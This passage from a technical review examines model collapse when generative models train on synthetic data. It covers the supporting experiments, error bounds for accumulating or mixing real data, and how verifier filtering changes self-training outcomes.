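$\mathcal D_n$ is the training set in round $n$, $\mathcal G_n$ is the set of images the trained model generates, and $\kappa$ is a distance between images. A score near zero means the model is reproducing its training set. The score doesn't measure quality, because pure noise would also be far from every training image.

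With 32,768 images, the first models produced novel pictures, but after several rounds their successors could only copy their training images. The score fell almost exponentially, though more slowly for larger starting sets. With 1,024 images, the models copied in every round, including the first. Their pictures looked fine because they were near-duplicates of real ones, but later rounds contained repeats and lost parts of the original set.

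The size of the training set stayed the same throughout each run, so it can't explain why the later models copied more. Shi and colleagues attribute the change to the set's entropy, a measure of how spread out the images are. They estimated it as

$$\hat H(\mathcal D)=c+\frac{d}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\log\varepsilon(x)$$

where $\varepsilon(x)$ is the distance from image $x$ to its nearest neighbour in the same set, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $c$ is constant for a fixed set size. Across rounds and starting sizes, the entropy of the training set had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the generalisation score.

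Some of that correlation would appear even if neither quantity affected the other, because both depend on nearest-neighbour distances and both fall over successive rounds. Loops with different starting sizes lie along roughly the same line, which is some evidence of a further connection. But Shi and colleagues say they have no rigorous explanation of why the entropy falls.

Their loop is also a second case in which only one measure shows collapse. The average distance between nearest neighbours fell almost exponentially and was small after ten rounds, while the variance of the images decreased only slightly. The images had gathered into many tight clusters that together still covered about the same range, so tracking the variance alone would miss the collapse.

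The proposed remedy is to pick training images that are far apart. The greedy method starts with a random image and repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. It measures distance using features from a separate vision network. A less strict version accepts any image beyond a threshold distance from all the chosen ones, and lowers the threshold until the set is full.

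When the candidates included all earlier images, real and synthetic, greedy selection gave an FID of 44.7 in round 8, compared with 75.7 for random selection. But real images tend to lie far from the synthetic clusters, so greedy selection picks many of them. On a dataset of faces, 65% of the images it picked in round 8 were real, compared with 12.5% under random selection. Some of the improvement must therefore come from recovering real data.

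Selection also helped when no real images were available. In another CIFAR-10 test, Shi and colleagues generated twice as many images as the usual training set held and kept different shares of them:

| Share of generated images kept | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 56.0 | 44.7 | 40.0 | 38.2 | 49.5 |

Throwing away a fifth of the images produced a better model than training on all of them. This is better evidence for the method than the generalisation score, which tends to rise when the training images are farther apart, regardless of what the model has learned.

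### A small decline in larger language models

Most language-model experiments on collapse have used very small models. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, used OLMo-2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, whose pretraining text is public. In each of three rounds, a model generated one billion tokens and then continued pretraining on them, keeping its weights. The prompts were empty or consisted of 3 or 64 tokens from the original corpus. The team measured perplexity on that corpus and the average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading. With empty prompts, the results were:

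| | 7B score | 7B perplexity | 13B score | 13B perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 65.3 | 9.61 |
| After round 1 | 59.5 | 11.34 | 64.5 | 9.32 |
| After round 2 | 58.9 | 11.65 | 64.2 | 9.96 |
| After round 3 | 58.6 | 11.84 | 63.6 | 10.24 |

Both models got slightly worse, losing 1.3 and 1.7 points on the benchmarks, and perplexity rose by about 7%. In Shumailov and colleagues' much smaller model, perplexity rose by roughly 60% to 80%. Longer prompts made little difference. The tables have no error bars, so changes of a few tenths of a point could easily be due to chance, though the steady decline over three rounds probably isn't.

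The 13B model's perplexity improved in the first round, from 9.61 to 9.32, although Nakamura and colleagues write that perplexity never improved. The table of control runs lists what appears to be the same model, with identical benchmark scores, but its perplexity rises there from 10.50 to 10.60. They don't explain why the values differ, so I wouldn't read much into the improvement.

They also tested whether filtering would help. They had the 7B model generate three billion tokens, ranked the texts by their perplexity under the same model, and trained it on the lowest, middle or highest third. After one round, the benchmark averages were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, compared with 59.5 without filtering and 59.9 before this training. Training on the middle third avoided the small benchmark loss, but filtering never raised the average above its starting point, and perplexity was slightly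 worse than without filtering.

In a test of text quality, GPT-4o chose the original corpus over the 7B model's text in 79% of comparisons in the first round and 84% in the third, even with 64-token prompts. A diversity score based on how similar the texts were to each other had no consistent relationship with the benchmarks. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the poor quality of the generated text did more damage than a lack of diversity.

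The controls trained each model on a billion real tokens with the same settings, to rule out the training procedure as the cause. For the 7B model, text from its second-stage pretraining corpus raised the average from 59.9 to 60.6. Text from its original corpus apparently raised it to 66.3. That gain is hard to believe for one billion more tokens of familiar data, and the paper doesn't explain it.

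At 13B, real data didn't raise the benchmark average either, though it did lower perplexity. The average stayed at 65.3 with the second-stage corpus and fell to 65.1 with the original one, compared with 64.5 for self-generated text. The benchmark loss attributable to synthetic data is therefore 0.6 points when measured against the original-corpus control, rather than the full 0.8-point drop from the starting average.

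### Recursive data and carried-over weights

Nakamura and colleagues' loop passes on both data and weights, so the decline could come from either. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, tried to separate the two. They ran two 50-round loops that fine-tuned OPT-125m only on synthetic text, which the model generated by continuing about 1,000 short passages of technical documentation. One loop started from the original model every round, and the other started from the previous round's model.

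After each round, the model answered a fixed set of prompts, and a separate frozen network turned every answer into an embedding, a vector of $m=384$ numbers that represents its meaning. With the $n$ embeddings as the columns of a matrix $M$, the team computed

$$\log\det(MM^\top)-m\log n=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log\frac{\lambda_j}{n}$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the eigenvalues of $MM^\top$. (In practice they add a small constant to each eigenvalue to keep the logarithm finite.) Each eigenvalue shows how much the answers spread along one direction. If the answers become alike, they stop using some directions, those eigenvalues approach zero, and the sum falls sharply.

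When each round restarted from the original model, the measure had fallen by 139 after five rounds and by 151 after fifty, so nearly all the loss came in the first five. When each round continued from the previous round's weights, the measure had fallen by 1,537 at the end. Averaged over 384 directions, a fall of 151 means that the typical eigenvalue shrank by about a third, and a fall of 1,537 means that it shrank by about 98%. The loop with carried-over weights was also very uneven. Its total drop was 1,323 at round 34, 305 at round 35, and 1,285 at round 36, so any single round is a poor summary.

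The contrast is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of carrying over the weights. The carried-over model made five passes over the data in each of 50 rounds, or 250 in all, while each restarted model made only five. Training that long on about 1,000 short passages might narrow a model's answers even if all the passages were real, and the experiment had no control for this. The two loops also soon trained on different text, because a more damaged model generates worse data for the next round.

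Simpler measures give a smaller gap. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.73 to 0.33 with restarts and from 0.72 to 0.25 with carried-over weights. The concentration of repeated phrases, calculated as the sum of their squared shares, ended about seven times higher with carried-over weights. The loop with carried-over weights did worse on all three measures, but the size of the gap varied widely.

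Gu and colleagues also computed a more cautious bound, which allows for embeddings outside the sample. In the carried-over loop, this bound rose by more than 1,900 in round 19 but ended almost where it began. They interpret the disagreement between the two measures as a sign of early collapse. They may be right, but the bound is hard to use as a warning because it can rise steeply while the answers are losing variety.

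### Is collapse inherent to naive self-training?

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that collapse is "inherent" to naive self-training, in which a model trains on its own unselected output. They also conclude that reported self-improvement depends on people designing pipelines that bring in outside intelligence.

There is a simple reason to expect no improvement from the naive version. If a model trains on its own samples at temperature 1, without selection, the average gradient at the first step is

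$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\sum_x\nabla_\theta\,p_\theta(x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

On average, training on the samples pushes the parameters in no particular direction. The remaining changes come from noise in the finite sample and any bias from the optimiser or the sampling method. Noise is more likely to harm a well-trained model than to help it, which fits both the lack of improvement and the small decline.

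Most of these runs collapsed if any increase in error counts as collapse, but none did if the increase must be catastrophic. Three rounds are too few to show whether the error would keep rising or level off. One family of models and one training recipe are also too little evidence for the word "inherent."

*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on each other's output. In these networks, whether a model collapses depends on whether its data can be traced back to a model with no stable source of information. A model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model supplying it learns from stable sources. A closed loop has no stable source, so collapse is more plausible there than for synthetic data in general.

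The experiments provide little evidence on the other half of the conclusion, about where self-improvement comes from. The only selection Nakamura and colleagues tried used the model's own perplexity, which adds no outside information, and they ran none of the pipelines that others have credited with improvement.

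## Replacing, accumulating and mixing data

Most of the loops described so far discard the original data after the first round, but few developers would deliberately throw away good real data. The outcome depends heavily on which earlier data each new model is trained on and whether new real data continue to be added.

### Fixed and fresh real data

*Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared three training loops for image generators. The first trains each new model only on synthetic images. The second adds the same real dataset in every round, and the third adds newly collected real images. The researchers called the decline they found Model Autophagy Disorder (MAD), by analogy with mad cow disease.

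Alemohammad and colleagues also varied how the models sampled. Image generators usually have a setting that makes pictures cleaner but less varied by sampling closer to the most typical outputs, much like a low temperature in a language model. The team measured quality with a score called precision and variety with one called recall. With the setting off and only synthetic images to train on, both scores fell. A GAN trained on photographs of faces developed cross-hatched marks that grew stronger every round, and by round 10 a diffusion model's handwritten digits were illegible. With the setting on, variety fell faster, until the digit model produced little more than one version of each digit. The pictures stayed realistic, so a developer who checked only image quality would have missed the loss of variety.

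Including the fixed real dataset in every round slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. Most of these runs kept the real images but only the newest synthetic ones, so they don't show what happens when a developer keeps all the images from every round.

Fresh real data gave a better result. The error settled at a level that didn't depend on how good the first model was. In simulations with Gaussians, the team also asked how many real samples a model trained only once would need to do equally well. With unbiased sampling, it always needed more than the number of fresh real samples per round, so the synthetic data helped. With biased sampling, synthetic data helped only up to a threshold, and the tolerable ratio of synthetic to real data shrank as the amount of real data increased.

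### Why keeping everything limits the error

Gerstgrasser and colleagues derive the error for the linear-regression loop of the previous section in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*. If each round fits only the newest data, the expected squared error after $n$ rounds is $n$ times that of the first fit. The noise $\varepsilon_n$ in batch $n$ causes an error $e_n=(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top\varepsilon_n$ in a fit to that batch alone.

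Now suppose each model trains on all the batches so far. Because the inputs are the same in every batch, the fit to all of them is the average of the separate fits. The $n-1$ older batches average to $\hat\beta_{n-1}$, and the newest one gives $\hat\beta_{n-1}+e_n$, so

$$\hat\beta_n=\frac{(n-1)\hat\beta_{n-1}+(\hat\beta_{n-1}+e_n)}{n}=\hat\beta_{n-1}+\frac{e_n}{n}$$

Each new error enters with weight $1/n$, and its square with weight $1/n^2$. With $T$ data points per batch, $d$ input dimensions and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is

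$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\Big(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{n^2}\Big)\;<\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The fraction in front is the error of the first fit. Relative to that fit, the errors are:

| Round | Newest data only | Newest data only, set grows each round | All data kept | All data kept, every batch real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
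| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| Limit | unbounded | unbounded | 1.645 | 0 |

The middle column shows the case where round $n$ uses $nT$ samples from the latest model, so the training sets are as large as the accumulated ones. The error still grows without limit, though only logarithmically, so size alone doesn't explain the benefit of keeping old data.

The proof assumes a linear true relationship, independent Gaussian inputs with equal variance, and $T\ge d+2$. It also assumes that every batch has the same size and noise level, and that the models sample without bias. The bound holds even though real data make up only $1/n$ of the training set by round $n$, because most of the synthetic data still carry information from the real data. The second batch comes from a model fitted to the real data, the third from a model fitted to the first two batches, and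 so on.

Accumulating data bounds the error, but Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Synthetic Data* that a learner who gave all the weight to the first, real batch would keep the error at 1 instead of letting it rise towards 1.645. Accumulation is mainly useful when developers can't tell which data are real.

### Tests on neural networks

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so even the "real" data here are synthetic.) Each round generated a new dataset of the same size. The table gives the loss on held-out original stories, where lower is better:

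| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, all data kept | Round 4, newest only | Round 4, newest only, same total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 |
| The same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | not run |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Keeping the old data prevented the damage even at low temperature, where the theory's assumption of unbiased sampling fails. The loss even fell, probably because the models trained for longer rather than because the synthetic stories added anything. Each model made only one pass over its data, so a larger dataset meant more training. With a fifth of the stories, accumulating data for four rounds lowered the loss from 2.56 to 2.28, while training the first model for three passes over the original fifth lowered it to 1.99.

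The results for other kinds of model were more mixed. A diffusion model that generates the three-dimensional shapes of molecules kept a roughly constant loss for eight rounds when the data accumulated. With replacement, almost all the damage came in the first synthetic round. A VAE trained on photographs of faces still got worse under accumulation, but much more slowly than under replacement. Its samples continued to vary in major respects such as gender, but *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* reports that glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. The VAE could still reconstruct glasses and hats when given real photographs that contained them, so it had kept the ability to draw them but rarely did so when sampling.

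### How general is the bound?

*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound from linear regression to a large family of statistical models. The proof covers logistic regression and exponential families, which include the Gaussian, binomial and Poisson distributions. With many samples per round, each fit lands close to the true parameters, where the errors of all these models behave like those of a Gaussian. A researcher can therefore compare ways of reusing data by simulating one simple random process instead of analysing each model separately.

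This universality depends on large samples and on estimators that behave well near the true parameter values. Dey and Donoho also assume that the inputs come from a known distribution and that the loop regenerates only the outputs. A language model that writes whole documents has to learn the distribution of both, and it may have too many parameters to estimate reliably from the rare material in its data. The theory makes it plausible that accumulation helps large networks, but the factor of 1.645 may not hold for them.

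Accumulation also takes more compute each round, since the training set in round 10 is ten times as large as in round 1. Kazdan and colleagues (2024) study a fixed training budget, where each model trains on a fixed-size random sample of everything kept so far. When the task is to estimate the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, drawing the subsample adds a little noise, some of which passes into the next synthetic batch. This makes the estimate somewhat less accurate than training on all the data. With large samples, the squared error in round 2 is about 1.75 times that of the first fit. It rises to 2.65 times by round 10 and levels off at $\pi^2/2-2\approx2.93$ times.

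### Keeping real data at a constant share

Another option is to keep the real dataset but only the newest synthetic data. Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied this for models that continue training from the previous round's weights. Let $r$ be the number of synthetic samples per real sample. With unlimited samples, they show that the loop is stable near the best available model if

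$$r\Big(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\kappa}\Big)<\frac12$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the real distribution and the best model that the architecture allows, $\kappa$ measures how sharply the real data determine the parameters, and $L$ measures how much that sharpness can vary between data items. "Stable" means that a model that starts close enough to the best one returns towards it. Even with a perfect architecture, where $\varepsilon=0$, the condition requires more than two real samples for every synthetic one. If $L\varepsilon/\kappa$ were 0.25, the limit would be 0.4 synthetic samples per real one, or about 29% of the training data.

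The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For the mean of a Gaussian with known variance, the loop settles at

$$1+\frac{r}{1+2r}$$

times the squared error of the first fit. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data this is 1.33, and no finite ratio takes it above 1.5. At equal amounts the result is also better than the 1.645 from keeping everything, because real data remain half of the training set instead of dwindling. In a test on photographs of faces, Bertrand and colleagues found that a diffusion model retrained on half real and half synthetic images produced pictures of similar quality to one retrained on real images only. That mixture contains at least twice as much synthetic data per real image as their condition allows, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

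None of these loops can improve on the original fit on average. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (He, Xu and Cheng, 2025) compares this to bootstrapping, which resamples a dataset to estimate uncertainty but can't add information to it.

### What synthetic data add when real data keep arriving

Synthetic data can help when each round brings new real data and developers can't keep the old real data, perhaps for privacy reasons. The previous model's output then carries forward what that model learned from earlier batches, though imperfectly.

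Suppose each round estimates a Gaussian mean from a new real batch and $m$ synthetic samples per real one, giving the real batch a weight $w$. Let $V$ be the long-run squared error, relative to that of a fit to one real batch. The synthetic samples carry the previous model's error $V$ plus their own sampling error $1/m$, so

$$V=w^2+(1-w)^2\Big(V+\frac1m\Big)$$

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, treating all samples alike ($w=0.5$) gives $V=0.667$. The best weight on the real data is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, which gives $V=0.618$. With nine synthetic samples per real one, treating all samples alike gives $V=0.53$, while the best weight, $w=0.28$, gives $V=0.28$.

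He and colleagues found the same best weights for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, and for a method that assumes no particular shape for the distribution. Mixing without weights was always worse than the best weighting, and the gap can become arbitrarily large when synthetic data dominate. Weighting only works if the developer can tell real from synthetic data. He and colleagues suggest using watermarks and detectors, but detector errors would reduce the benefit.

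Amin and colleagues look at the harder case in which nobody can tell the data apart. Every round adds a batch in which a share $s$ is synthetic, and the learner keeps everything and weights it equally. For estimating a mean, the error after $t$ rounds falls roughly as

$$\frac1t\;\text{ if } s<\tfrac12,\qquad\frac{1}{t^{\,2(1-s)}}\;\text{ if } \tfrac12<s<1$$

When the synthetic share $s$ is below one half, synthetic data change only the constant factor in the error and not the rate at which it falls. The error falls much more slowly once $s$ exceeds one half. At $s=0.9$, halving the error takes 32 times as many rounds instead of twice as many. At $s=1$, only the first batch is real, and the result is the familiar limit of $\pi^2/6$.

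Amin and colleagues consider a classification problem in which a learner has to find a threshold on a line, with points on one side labelled 0 and points on the other labelled 1. In each new batch, the previous model labels a share $s$ of the points and the rest have true labels. If $s$ is above one half, most new labels in any region where the model is wrong repeat its mistake. The standard approach, empirical risk minimisation (the "ERM" in the paper's subtitle), picks the threshold with the fewest errors on the combined data, so it may never correct the mistake, even though true labels keep arriving. Amin and colleagues prove that other algorithms reach the correct answer at any level of contamination, but they ignore how much computation these algorithms need, so the proof doesn't give developers a practical method.

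### Can a small synthetic share stop progress?

Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) that a small, constant share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This seems to contradict the results on accumulation, in which the error stays bounded even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose a learner estimates a mean from $N$ samples with variance $\sigma^2$. A share $p$ of them comes from a synthetic source whose mean is wrong by $b$. If the learner treats all the samples alike, the expected squared error is

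$$(pb)^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

More data reduce the second term but not the first. With $p=1\%$ and $b=0.5\sigma$, the two terms are equal at 40,000 samples, and beyond that the first is larger. Discarding the synthetic data and using only the real 99% already gives a lower error from about 400 samples onwards.

The main difference is in the quality gap between the synthetic and real data. In the example, $b$ stays the same however much data the learner collects. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' loop, the synthetic data are wrong only because earlier models were trained on finite samples. Making every batch ten times as large would improve those models too, so the error in every round would fall about tenfold. As the amount of data grows, a small share of synthetic data with a fixed flaw can therefore become worse than a large share whose flaws shrink.

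The papers also compare the error with different baselines, which can lead to different but correct descriptions of the same loop. Gerstgrasser and colleagues compare each round with the first model, and 1.55 times its error after ten rounds looks harmless. Someone who expected ten times as much data to give a tenth of the error would compare 1.55 with 0.10 and see a serious failure.

So the results don't conflict, but their practical implications depend on where the synthetic data come from. A web crawl contains text from many older models, and collecting more pages doesn't correct those models' mistakes. The assumption of a fixed gap seems more accurate for this text, at least where the models share a mistake instead of making different ones that partly cancel out. A shrinking gap is more plausible when a developer retrains its own model on ever larger datasets, although the consistent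 errors from architecture and sampling would remain.

Both theories also assume that the real data come from the distribution the developer wants to match. This is often false in pretraining, because raw web text contains a lot that no one wants a model to imitate. Synthetic text can then be closer to that distribution than the real data are.

### Mixtures in pretraining

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, tested this at a much larger scale, training over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The real data were unfiltered English web pages from Common Crawl. Mistral-7B, an open language model, produced three kinds of synthetic text:

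- web pages rewritten in clear prose similar to Wikipedia's
- web pages rewritten as questions and answers
- new textbook chapters, written from keywords or outlines taken from web pages

For each kind, the team trained models on synthetic text alone and on mixtures that were one-third or two-thirds synthetic. It measured their loss on Wikipedia text and 14 other collections of English, none of them code or mathematics.

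Training on rewritten text alone was no better than training on the web pages. But a mixture of one-third rewritten and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone 5 to 10 times faster at larger data budgets. Doubling the rewritten share to two-thirds made little difference to models of 1 billion parameters. The best share found in a search over ratios tended towards about 30% rewritten text, though it depended on the size of the model and the dataset.

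Generated textbooks were riskier than rewritten web pages, and training on them alone gave clearly higher losses than training on web text. A mix with one-third textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mix with two-thirds did worse than pure web text. Textbooks were probably riskier because the generator has to supply nearly all of a chapter's content, whereas a rewritten page keeps most of what its human author wrote.

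Larger generators didn't reliably produce better training text than those with about 8 billion parameters. Word frequencies didn't explain the results either, since Common Crawl covered the widest range of words and had the word distribution closest to the test texts but didn't produce the best models. Narrow synthetic text still has a drawback, because some words that were common in the tests but rare in the training data raised the loss.

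To predict larger runs, Kang and colleagues fitted the loss of a 1-billion-parameter model as a function of the number of training tokens $D$:

$$\hat{\mathcal L}(D)=\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. If synthetic text stopped progress in the way Dohmatob and colleagues describe, mixtures containing it would have a higher $E$ than web text alone. When the team extended the curves to 8 trillion tokens, the one-third textbook mixture still had a lower predicted loss than pure web text. This is only weak evidence against a harmful floor on the loss, because the team fitted the curves to runs of at most 100 billion tokens and checked them at 200 billion, and 8 trillion is 40 times that.

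Larger models tolerated synthetic text less well, and the advantage of the one-third textbook mixture over web text appeared to shrink as models grew. The team again extrapolated a long way, from 3 billion parameters to 400 billion.

The speed-up also depends on a weak baseline. Developers normally filter web text heavily, and Kang and colleagues compare rewriting to aggressive filtering, so some of the five- to tenfold gain might disappear against a well-filtered corpus. The experiments cover only one round, with text generated by a separate, instruction-trained model. They show that mixing in another model's text can speed up pretraining, but not what happens when the resulting models are used to generate the next corpus.

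### Models that learn from one another

On the web, models train on one another's output as well as their own. Vu and colleagues (2025) study this for linear regression, with every model learning from all the others. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* summarises their results as showing that interaction can improve the models but also make them more alike. Each model can pick up concepts that its own data lacked, so the models can end up sharing the same concepts.

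Both effects appear in a group of ten models that estimate the same Gaussian mean, each from its own real dataset of $T$ samples. In every round, each model sends $T$ new samples to every member of the group, itself included, and each member refits to the $10T$ samples it receives. After the first exchange, each model's expected squared error drops to a fifth of its original value, because the models have pooled ten independent datasets. The expected squared difference between any two models falls to a tenth of its original value. No more real data arrive, so the expected squared error then rises by 0.01 of its original value each round. By the 81st exchange it has returned to its original value, and most of the error is now common to all ten models.

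*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* covers groups in which each model learns only from certain others. It defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. A stable source is either natural data or a model that no longer changes. One of its examples has six members:

| Member | Learns from | Collapses? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | nobody (stable sources) | no |
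| 3 | 1 and 2 | no |
| 4 | only itself | yes |
| 5 | 2 and 4 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | no |

Member 6 trains only on another model's output but doesn't collapse. Member 5 learns directly from a stable source, yet it collapses because it also learns from member 4. If half of its data come from member 4, it inherits half of that model's error, and so a quarter of the squared error. Since member 4's squared error grows without limit, member 5's does too.

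For a developer whose models resemble member 5, adding more stable data slows the damage but doesn't stop it as long as a fixed share of the data comes from member 4. To stop it, the developer has to remove member 4's output, or member 4 has to start learning from a stable source. The theorems cover linear regression and, for large samples, many other models that minimise an average loss. They assume that all the members have the same target distribution and train on everything they receive, without selecting the better samples.

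## How selecting the generated data changes the outcome

The loops in the previous section trained on everything the models produced. Developers usually select which samples to train on, and this selection can turn a loop that loses information into one that improves the model.

### Selection as reweighting

Suppose a verifier accepts sample $x$ with probability $a(x)$. The accepted samples then follow the distribution

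$$q(x)=\frac{a(x)\,p_t(x)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[a]}$$

The denominator is the overall share of samples that the verifier accepts. If each new model reproduces $q$ exactly and the verifier never changes, the distribution after $t$ rounds is proportional to $a(x)^t\,p_0(x)$, so small differences in acceptance compound. If the verifier accepts one kind of sample 10% more often than another, the ratio of the first kind to the second grows by a factor of about 117 over 50 rounds.

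Outside information can enter only through $a$. A verifier that accepts at random has a constant $a$ and leaves the distribution unchanged. If acceptance depends on an answer key, a set of software tests or a person's taste, the training data carry information about that source. If it depends only on the model's own probabilities, selection can move probability between outputs but adds no outside information.

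Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the verifier accepts 180 of the 200 right ones and 80 of the 800 wrong ones, so 69% of the kept answers are right. A model that reproduces this data is right 69% of the time, and a second round of filtering and training raises this to 95%. The odds of a right answer grow ninefold each round, from 1:4 to 9:4 to 81:4.

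The example depends on the model having some chance of solving every problem. If it always solved a fifth of them and never solved the rest, selection would keep right answers only to problems the model could already solve.

Now suppose that 5% of all answers are wrong in a way the verifier always accepts:

| Round | Right | Wrong, usually rejected | Wrong, always accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 75% | 5% |
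| 1 | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| 2 | 74% | 3% | 23% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 10 | 58% | 0% | 42% |
| 20 | 33% | 0% | 67% |

For the first two rounds, the loop mostly removes ordinary errors. After that, the wrong answers that the verifier always accepts slowly replace the right ones, because the verifier still rejects a tenth of the right answers each round. The share of answers that the verifier accepts rises throughout, so a developer who tracked only that number would think the model was steadily improving.

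### How accurate the verifier has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, derive a threshold for the simpler task of sorting items into two classes. A generator labels the items and gets a share $p$ of them wrong. The verifier keeps a right label with probability $\phi$ and a wrong one with probability $\psi$. A new classifier trained on the kept labels then matches the best possible classifier everywhere if

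$$p<p_\star=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Above $p_\star$, the trained model gets every label wrong. At $p_\star$, exactly half of the kept labels are right. Without a verifier, $p_\star$ is 0.5. The verifier in the example above has $\psi/\phi=1/9$, which raises $p_\star$ to 0.9, so even a generator that is wrong 80% of the time would be good enough.

In the theorem, a classifier becomes perfect after one round. The model in the example reached only 69% because it samples answers in proportion to the training data, whereas a classifier outputs the majority label. A language model that always gives its most probable answer is closer to the classifier.

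The proof assumes unlimited synthetic data, a linear classifier, high-dimensional inputs such as two Gaussian clusters, and a verifier that decides on each item independently. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, object that treating generated data as noisy labels ignores how a real model's errors depend on the input. Because of this dependence, errors can be a small share of the kept data overall but the majority for one kind of problem.

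Feng and colleagues also trained a small transformer on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5×5 matrices. Its predictions were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it listed 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of matrices. The candidate it rated most probable was that accurate for only 19.2%, so the model's own probabilities did not help to select a good answer.

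The team then trained new transformers on these predictions. Training on ten million unverified predictions gave a worse model than the generator, even though the generator's original training set was only one-fiftieth the size. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The new model overtook the generator once $p_\star$ reached about 0.65, which corresponds to a verifier that keeps every right answer and about 54% of the wrong ones. The theory puts this threshold at the generator's error rate, and Feng and colleagues describe the two as close. But the error rate was about 80%, so the match is only rough, and a weaker verifier than the theory requires was enough.

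Feng and colleagues trained the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a dataset of 307,000 news articles with human-written summaries, then had it summarize all the articles. They kept the eighth of its summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. A model trained on this selection did better than one trained on every human summary, but a developer who lacks human summaries couldn't select this way. Llama-3 writes better summaries than Llama-2, yet selecting by Llama-3's perplexity worked about as well as selecting at random. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better verifier, and Feng and colleagues suggest measuring $p_\star$ before training.

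### Filtered self-training step by step

STaR (2022) is an early version of the method for language models. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a repeated cycle in which the model writes step-by-step solutions, and the developers discard those with wrong final answers and fine-tune the original model on the rest. ReST (2023) instead used a reward model trained on human preferences to rank and filter the outputs. ReST-EM, the first section's example of a loop, left out the human-written data that ReST had added.

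Amin and colleagues ran a loop of this kind for five rounds on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. In each round, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,000 school mathematics problems, a program kept those with the right answer, and the team fine-tuned the latest model on them. The team also tried a variant called boosting, which sends problems without a correct solution to a second source, the labeler, and adds its answers to the training data even though some are wrong. They repeated the experiment with 374 programming problems and 32 attempts at each. These are the scores on test problems:

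| Training | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.9% | 27.4% |
| Human-written solutions, one round | 36.9% | 25.8% |
| All generated solutions | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Correct generated solutions only | 37.1% | 32.0% |
| Boosting | 44.6% | 32.8% |
| Boosting, labeler given random problems | 42.0% | 33.4% |

The same training loop made the model worse when its output was unfiltered and much better when it was filtered. In mathematics, training on filtered output worked as well as training on human-written solutions. Directing the labeler to the hard problems helped a little in mathematics and not at all in programming, where the training set was very small. The model solved 70% of the programming training problems in at least one of 32 attempts before filtered training and 69% after it, so its higher scores don't necessarily mean it gained new abilities.

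*Escaping Collapse* also proves that boosting can bring accuracy on the training problems as close to 100% as one likes. It requires

$$T\ge\frac{\log(2/\varepsilon)}{\beta}+\frac{2\alpha}{\beta\varepsilon}+1\;\text{ rounds and }\;k\ge\frac{2\log T+\log|P|}{\beta}\;\text{ attempts per problem}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error rate, $|P|$ is the number of problems, $\alpha$ is the total weight of the labeler's answers in each round, and $\beta$ is the share of them that are right. With 7,000 problems, $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=\varepsilon=0.01$, the model reaches 99% accuracy within 74 rounds at 175 attempts per problem. The theorem allows a 1 in 74 chance of failure.

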